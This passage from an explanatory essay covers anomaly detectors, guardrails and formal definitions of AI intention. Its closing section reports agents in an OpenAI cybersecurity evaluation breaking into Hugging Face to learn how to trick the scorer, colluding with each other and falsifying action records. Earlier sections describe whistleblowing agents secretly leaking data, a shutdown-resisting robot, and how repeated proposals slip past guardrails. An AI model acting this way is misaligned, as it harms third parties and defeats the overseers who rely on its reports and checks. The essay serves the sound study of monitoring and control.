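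Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Results differed greatly between subjects. On Llama, the average AUROC across all the methods Johnston and colleagues tried was 0.932 for addition but 0.494, no better than chance, for questions about city populations, although the model had learned the faulty rule there too. They conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Detection was easier on most subjects in an earlier version of the test, which used only two names. Some of that success probably came from detecting an unfamiliar name.

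Using several detectors helps less than one might hope. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another activation-based method across subjects and layers, so the two tend to fail on the same subjects and layers.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the model's answer to a new input. If the new answer relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. They flag the input as anomalous if the average correlation is low.

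They tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The table gives the AUROC on three backdoored versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
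| A trigger trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The method also did well on backdoored image classifiers. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, it averaged 0.93 on a measure that combines attacks stopped with accuracy kept, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. For these scores, Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best result, which a company facing unknown attacks could not do.

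Backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to use parts of the network that ordinary answers hardly depend on, because otherwise it would spoil those answers. That is plausible for planted behaviour, but a tendency to flatter, which a model may learn along with ordinary politeness, could use mostly the same parts of the network as normal behaviour and be much harder to distinguish from it.

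The newest results concern harmful responses from ordinary models. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from six models at the end of each response. They used about 206,000 safe examples per model to define normal activations. The harmful test responses came from the datasets BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (adversarial attacks).

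Their own methods convert the activations into features, cluster the safe responses and compare each new response with the nearest cluster, using only a small set of features. The table shows the average share of harmful responses that four methods caught when flagging 5% of safe ones.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Mixture of bell curves | Clusters with learned features | Classifier trained on harmful examples |
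|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 26.4% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 45.8% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8% | 63.9% | 58.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.1% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.1% | 62.4% | 64.2% | 94.2% |

These detectors clearly pick up some signs of harm without ever seeing a harmful example, but where harm is rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce far more false alerts than true ones. The classifier does much better, but it learns from labelled examples of harm. Chen and colleagues regard the gap as a tradeoff for not assuming that anyone knows in advance what harm will look like.

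### Unusual does not mean harmful

A high anomaly score shows only that the trusted data contain little like the new input, which may still be harmless. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this problem by adding harmless responses on two kinds of task that were missing from the trusted data. For the simpler of their two methods, the AUROC fell below 0.5 on three of the six models. On the smallest model, a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one only 27% of the time, because the detector rated responses on the new tasks as more anomalous than harmful ones.

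Labels largely solved this problem. Harmful responses and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues adjusted each cluster's scores using labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the AUROC of their two methods to between 0.96 and 0.99. But the detector relied on those labels, rather than on unusualness, to identify which unfamiliar clusters were harmful. The labelled harmless examples also came from the same two tasks as the test, so a third new task might cause the same problem.

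Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the trusted training data so they stop causing alerts. Their benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure these false alarms. Someone still has to judge correctly which anomalies are harmless, because the detector will treat anything in the trusted data as normal.

An alert may not mean that the answer is wrong. Johnston and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method give the same answer, and 0.790 where the answers differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect an odd method even when the answer is correct, since the method may fail next time. An analyst who checks only the answer will therefore dismiss many genuine alerts as false.

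Anomaly detectors can also make the opposite error and miss harm that looks familiar. If the investigating monitor collected unneeded passwords throughout the trusted period, collecting another one matches its normal behavior. Harm can also be too gradual to notice. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026) contrasts brute-force attacks, which appear as sudden bursts, with theft that moves data out slowly over weeks.

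Suppose a thief adds 10 megabytes an hour to the backup server's usual 200. This raises the average hourly score by only 0.02, far too little to matter when the threshold is 5.4 above the minimum. After six weeks he has about 10 gigabytes. The six-week average would then be more than six standard errors above normal, if traffic in different hours is independent, so a detector that scored that average could catch the theft. But a new product that brought in more customers could raise the average by the same amount and produce the same score.

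### Monitors that only report and monitors that act

An analyst can review a detector's score, or the score can trigger a response automatically. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes an automatic system. It measures how a model's activations change from one layer to the next as the model processes a prompt, and combines these measurements into a score before the model generates any text. If the score is above a threshold, the system abstains from answering.

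The main argument for a switch is that it acts faster than an analyst. If an agent runs a command every two seconds and an analyst takes nine minutes to respond to an alert, the agent runs 270 more commands that a switch would have prevented.

The main argument against blocking is that a mistaken block interrupts the agent's work, whereas a mistaken alert wastes some of the analyst's time. Agents take many steps, so even a low error rate can interrupt many tasks. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, a task of 100 harmless commands has a 37% chance of finishing without an interruption. At 0.1%, the chance is 90%. Blocking can also cause harm directly, for example by preventing the agent from disconnecting a server that is leaking data.

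Some designs fall between the two. Keenan and colleagues envisage a low-threshold detector that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to their own method, which needs many runs of the model for each input. Only a detection by the second method would then interrupt anything. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for anomalies in an agent's whole sequence of steps and try to locate the step that went wrong, so that the scaffold can return to that point and try again. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it works only for steps that the scaffold can undo, such as changing a file but not sending an email.

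Acting also limits the feedback a monitor can learn from. An analyst who investigates an alert usually finds out whether it was justified. But when a guardrail blocks a command, nobody sees what the command would have done, so the record is the same whether the block prevented a disaster or interrupted the agent needlessly. If the company retrains the guardrail to minimise recorded incidents, it can get a perfect score by blocking everything. Training then rewards its risk estimates for preventing incidents rather than for being accurate.

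The company can avoid this by keeping the two parts separate. Engineers train the predictor only for accuracy on a fixed record, as the Scientist AI's design requires, and adjust the threshold themselves when the guardrail blocks too much or too little. They can run a random sample of blocked commands in a sandbox to get evidence about them.

### What a switch adds to a predictor

A guardrail can be goal-directed even if its predictor is disinterested. The blocking monitor on its own fails the adaptation test because it keeps sending "block" after a fault has reversed the firewall's commands. A guardrail that follows Bengio and colleagues' rule would pass once its predictor had learned about the fault, because the estimated harm of "disconnect" would rise and the scaffold would withhold the command.

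The guardrail's output therefore depends on what its actions would cause. It is in effect a planner that can either run the command or withhold it, with a utility function that covers one kind of harm. It is a small agent by the definition used for the investigating monitor, although the predictor inside it has only made two predictions. Bengio and colleagues accept this and describe the guarded system as intentionally sensitive to consequences. An anomaly detector connected to a switch also acts on the world, but like the blocking monitor, it follows a rule without comparing outcomes.

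A guardrail has little agency because it can only accept or refuse what another system proposes. It would have more if it had more options to choose from. For example, a scaffold that used the same predictor to score a thousand commands by how well each would serve the user's goal, then ran the best one, would be a full planner, much like the agent that Bengio wants to build next.

Repeated proposals can have a similar effect. Suppose the predictor wrongly clears 2% of harmful commands, and the agent responds to each refusal by trying another version. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 harmful versions gets through. This can happen even when the agent is just persisting with its assignment and isn't looking for a weakness in the guardrail. A scaffold that calls an analyst after three refusals would reduce the chance to about 6%.

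### When an agent raises the alarm itself

An agent can also start monitoring people without being told to. The investigating monitor reads logs and messages to find intruders, and it may come across what looks like fraud by the organization that deployed it. According to *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026), recent evaluations showed AI agents can escalate such concerns or blow the whistle.

Feng and colleagues based one of their seven kinds of failure on whistleblowing scenarios that Anthropic described in 2025. In these conversations, the assistant secretly uses tools, for example to send sensitive user data to third parties or to change permissions and gain unauthorised access. Feng and colleagues class this as misalignment, and the secrecy is a good reason to do so. If the assistant openly refuses to continue, people can still correct a misunderstanding, which they can't do if it secretly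 messages an outsider.

An agent that reports suspected fraud without being asked is both detecting and acting, but nobody has chosen the threshold for reporting. If fraud is rare, most of the companies that even an accurate agent accuses will be honest, for the same reason that most of an intrusion detector's alerts are false. An analyst can close a false alert in minutes, but a company may spend months answering a regulator. The agent may also lack context that would explain what it saw, such as a lawyer's approval in a mailbox it can't read.

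The most direct way to prevent such reports is to remove the agent's means of sending them. An agent that can write only to a named internal contact can still raise a concern, and a person then decides whether to share it outside the company. Engineers can also state in the assignment what the agent should do if it finds evidence of a crime, or include unauthorised disclosure among the harms that the guardrail checks for. As with the passwords, how well new wording works depends on whether the agent is imitating whistleblowers in its training text or favours exposing the fraud.

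Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the agent the same evidence in two versions of a test. One version would state that the regulator already has all of the evidence, so a report would change nothing. If the agent reported just as often in that version, that would suggest imitation or a fixed habit. If it reported only when the regulator didn't yet know, that would be evidence that it chose the report for its effect.

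## When a system can be said to intend an outcome

Under formal definitions of intention, a system intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. The whistleblowing test works the same way, changing only whether the regulator will get the evidence regardless of what the system does.

### Causing, foreseeing and intending

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob caused and foresaw both results, but he intended only to collect the money. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway.

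People can also cause an outcome they want without intending it. In an older philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

In law, a person has direct intent when they want the result. Indirect intent covers side effects that are almost certain to follow, such as passengers' deaths when somebody blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it. The definition by Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent.

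An action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose the blocking monitor cuts off a customer, and a second firewall would have done so if the monitor hadn't. The monitor still cut the connection. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) deals with such cases by holding some facts as they actually were. Here, the second firewall did nothing. With that fact fixed, the customer would have stayed connected without the monitor's command, so the command is a cause.

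### The exact conditions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different causal models of the world and by a utility function. By their definition, the agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by taking action *a* if some set *O*′ that contains *O* meets two conditions:

- If the variables in *O*′ took the values that *a* would give them anyway, some alternative to *a* would have at least as high an expected utility as *a* has.
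- No smaller part of *O*′ is enough to make this true.

The agent intends to bring about a particular value of *O* if it intends to affect *O*, considers that value a possible result of *a*, and expects no other possible value to be better. If a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer and he dies, the last requirement means that she did not intend his death. She intended to affect whether he lived, but she expected survival to be better.

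*O*′ can be larger than *O* because people often act for several reasons. Suppose a man gains 50 units of utility from each of two deaths, and planting a bomb carries a 10% risk of prison, a loss of 200 units. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If one victim were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so he would still plant the bomb. If both were, doing nothing would be worth 100, so he would not. He therefore intends both deaths, though neither passes the test alone. The condition about smaller parts keeps side effects out of the set.

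The result depends on the alternatives the modeller considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who can support either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and each programme has an overhead of 1, so he chooses the first for a total of 8. If the alternative is the other programme, he intends to support only the schools, because the other programme would be worth 9 if five schools were guaranteed. If the alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

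Ward and colleagues find a more serious problem in the earlier definition's requirement that the intended value be the best one possible. In their example, a recommender gets utility when a user keeps watching, and it can show either what the user likes or something addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender. The definition implies that the only way the recommender intends the user to keep watching is by falling asleep, which it can't influence.

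Their own definition refers to settings, which are the background facts that a system doesn't control. Let π be the system's policy. The system intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables **Y** that contains *O*, and each variable in **Y** has its own set of settings. Setting *e* belongs to the set for every variable in *O*.
2. Some alternative policy π̂ satisfies E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with **Y** fixed]. "Fixed" means that each variable takes the value π would give it, but only in that variable's settings.
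3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

If the user is asleep, the app counts as watched under every policy. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting changes nothing, so the third condition removes the setting. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

### Who intended to cut off the customer?

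Suppose an honest customer logs in from a hotel abroad after three wrong passwords, and the company's software leads to her losing access. The blocking monitor is the easiest case to calculate. As before, a breach has a utility of −99 for the company and locking out an honest user has a utility of −1. If the chance of an attack is 9%, blocking the login has an expected utility of −0.91. The table shows the expected utility of letting the login pass if a particular result were going to happen anyway.

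| Guaranteed result | Utility of letting the login pass | At least as good as blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.91 | No |
| No breach occurs | 0 | Yes |
| The user loses access if she is honest | −9.82 | No |
| Another device cuts the connection | −0.91 | Yes |
| Another device cuts the connection, but only in an attack | 0 | Yes |

The engineer who chose the threshold intended to prevent a breach, and to cut connections as a means to that. She didn't intend to lock out honest customers. The definitions differ in the last two rows. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intended the monitor to cut this connection, whoever was using it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, she intended that only in the settings where the user is an attacker, because guaranteeing the cut in those settings alone would make letting the login pass the better choice.

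The other versions differ in who makes the decision that causes the customer to lose her access. The designer is the engineer who built the monitor, and the operator is the company or the analyst who uses it.

| Monitor | What happens | Did the system intend the lockout? | Did the designer? | Did the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | An analyst reads a high score and closes the account | No, because its training loss doesn't depend on who has access | No | No. She meant to stop a thief |
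| Alerting | An analyst receives an alert and closes the account | No. It would send the alert even if the account were already closed | No. She intended an analyst to look | No. She meant to stop a thief |
| Blocking | The program cuts the connection | No. It would send the same command if the connection were already dead | No, but she foresaw such cases | No, but the company foresaw them if it knew the threshold |
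| Investigating | The agent disables the account | Only if the lockout served its assignment | No | No |

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and from there to its utility. This supports the entry for the scoring monitor. A monitor trained for accuracy on a fixed record has no path from the customer's access to its training loss, so it cannot intend to lock the customer out. Rewarding it for each week with few open accounts would create such a path, and it could then intend the lockout.

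The investigating monitor could intend to lock out a customer it knew to be honest. It might disable her account so that she would phone support and confirm which logins were hers. The lockout is an intended means because the monitor would have no reason to disable the account if she were going to lose access anyway. By the same reasoning, a robot that resists being switched off because it still has to fetch the coffee intends to stay on, even though its only final goal is to fetch the coffee.

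Means and side effects can be hard to separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the collision and the man's death are separate variables in the model, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If they are one variable, that person intends the death. A similar question arises if the agent disables an honest customer's account to remove an intruder who is using it. Whether the agent intended to lock out the customer depends on whether "the account is disabled" and "the customer can't log in" are one variable or two.

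The engineer can be to blame for a lockout even if she didn't intend it. At this threshold she knows that some honest customers are almost certain to lose access, so a lawyer might say she indirectly intended that, though not that it would happen to this customer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. They calculate how much the action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, then reduce that figure if the alternative was more burdensome. Suppose the monitor could have asked for a code from the customer's phone, cutting the chance of a lockout from 100% to 5%. If the extra burden counts as a 10% reduction, the engineer's degree of blame is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. They also allow the calculation to use the probabilities she should have known, so she can't escape blame by not reading about false alarms.

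### Testing intention from outside

An auditor usually doesn't know a system's utility function or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, building on the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. The auditor fixes an outcome so that it will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system's policy changes. As in the other definition, the fixed variables and settings must be as few as possible. The two definitions agree if the system acts optimally after every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

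Researchers have applied the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When a coin was put directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places took the nearby coin and no longer headed for the end, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

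The tests on GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, are less conclusive. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model responded with advice to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it responded with advice to take the aspirin. In another test, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". Its attempts stopped when he said "banana" but continued when he said "apple".

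The definition of intention gave the wrong result in one case. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions described until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the extra sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

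Any test that adds a sentence has this problem, because the sentence also provides new evidence. A scoring monitor might lower its estimate after learning that an account is closed, because thieves seldom use closed accounts. This wouldn't show that it had intended the account to be closed. A model that only imitates people would also stop recommending an ambulance once one was on its way, because a person would. The behavioural definition attributes intentions to almost anything that adapts, and Ward and colleagues say it is more appropriate the more closely a system fits the description of a rational agent.

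### A statistical sign of intention

Bengio and colleagues concede that it is difficult to be sure that a system intends an outcome, but they propose a statistical sign of intention, which is that the system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if it has some signal that it is getting closer.

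The word "reliably" excludes most accidents. Suppose the company's stress-test script, which issues random firewall commands, has a one-in-a-million chance of locking out one particular customer and nobody else. If the company runs it a million times, there is a 63% chance that this happens at least once. An investigator who looks only at the run where it happened might suspect that it was deliberate. The chance of it happening by accident in ten runs out of ten is 10^−60.

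But a system can produce the same outcome repeatedly without aiming at it. Suppose the blocking monitor locks out the same customer ten Mondays in a row. If it locked out a random one in a thousand customers each week, the probability of this would be 10^−30. But she may travel for work and log in from a new hotel every Monday. The monitor's rule and her habits would then make the lockouts nearly certain, even though neither is directed at that outcome.

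Feedback loops are a harder case because they can drive events towards an extreme. The predictive-policing program eventually sent every patrol to one area. If a coin toss decided each patrol, the chance of a thousand in a row going to that area would be about 10^−301. The program looks strongly aimed at concentrating patrols when compared with that baseline, but the sign disappears if the baseline includes the loop, because the outcome is then expected. An investigator can therefore use the sign only after identifying the mechanisms that could produce the outcome without aiming at it.

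Intervening helps to distinguish the two explanations. When Ensign and colleagues corrected the data, patrols moved back towards the right split, and the program did nothing to counteract the correction. A system that aimed to concentrate patrols might have looked for another way to do it.

Bengio and colleagues use the sign mainly to support their safety argument, since their training gives no signal of progress towards a harmful outcome. But a feedback loop could still develop over several training runs without such a signal, because the results of a Predictor's answers may enter the next run. A later Predictor could correct for this if its records showed why people had collected each observation.

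### Reading the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Soon afterwards, the technology site The Decoder wrote that, according to OpenAI, the agents had done it to steal solutions to the tasks. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

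The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged without permission. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the most common reason in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

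The circumstances support this reading. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the code that was supposed to prove success. They didn't submit it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. This resembles the CoinRun test with the coin already in front of the agent. They had the code and kept going, so the code alone can't have been their goal. The comparison isn't exact, because they still lacked a legitimate-looking solution to go with the code.

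Under Ward and colleagues' definition, agents that joined to learn about the scorer intended to get into Hugging Face's systems as a means of doing so, though they recognised that this was outside their task. OpenAI did not intend the intrusion, and its instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one target program.

The definition also clarifies a finding about deception. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but Greenblatt reports that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. The falsified records were meant to fool the scorer. A person who read one could be misled just as badly, but that would be a side effect.

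The falsified records also weaken the evidence. METR found only small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better falsifications that it had missed. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which makes it more trustworthy than the record of their actions, though a model can have plans that it doesn't write down.

METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

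The most direct test would have been to tell the agents how the scorer worked and see whether they still attacked. METR couldn't run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher said that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent that joined mainly because another agent asked might have done so even if it already knew everything about the scorer. Attributing a single motive to all 700 agents is therefore a simplification, although the records suggest that most of them weren't trying to steal answers.

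### Whose intention counts in law

The EU's AI Act avoids these difficulties by looking at the purpose that the provider, usually the system's developer, intends it to have. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing who should get credit. Article 6(3) exempts a system for such a use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider must also intend the system to do at least one of the following:

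- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that is relevant to one of the listed uses.

The third item describes a kind of anomaly detector. A bank could use one to compare loan decisions with a credit officer's earlier ones and send unusual cases to a colleague for review. If the detector reversed those decisions automatically, it would no longer meet the condition, however accurate it was and whether or not it had a goal. The condition restricts the system's affordances, meaning what its output can change, more than its goal-directedness.

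The exemption never applies to a system for a listed use if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as people's finances, behaviour or performance at work. A detector that scored each loan applicant's reliability would therefore be high-risk even if a person made every decision. Checking one named officer's decisions might also count as profiling, because it could amount to evaluating her work.

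The duties for systems with the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.
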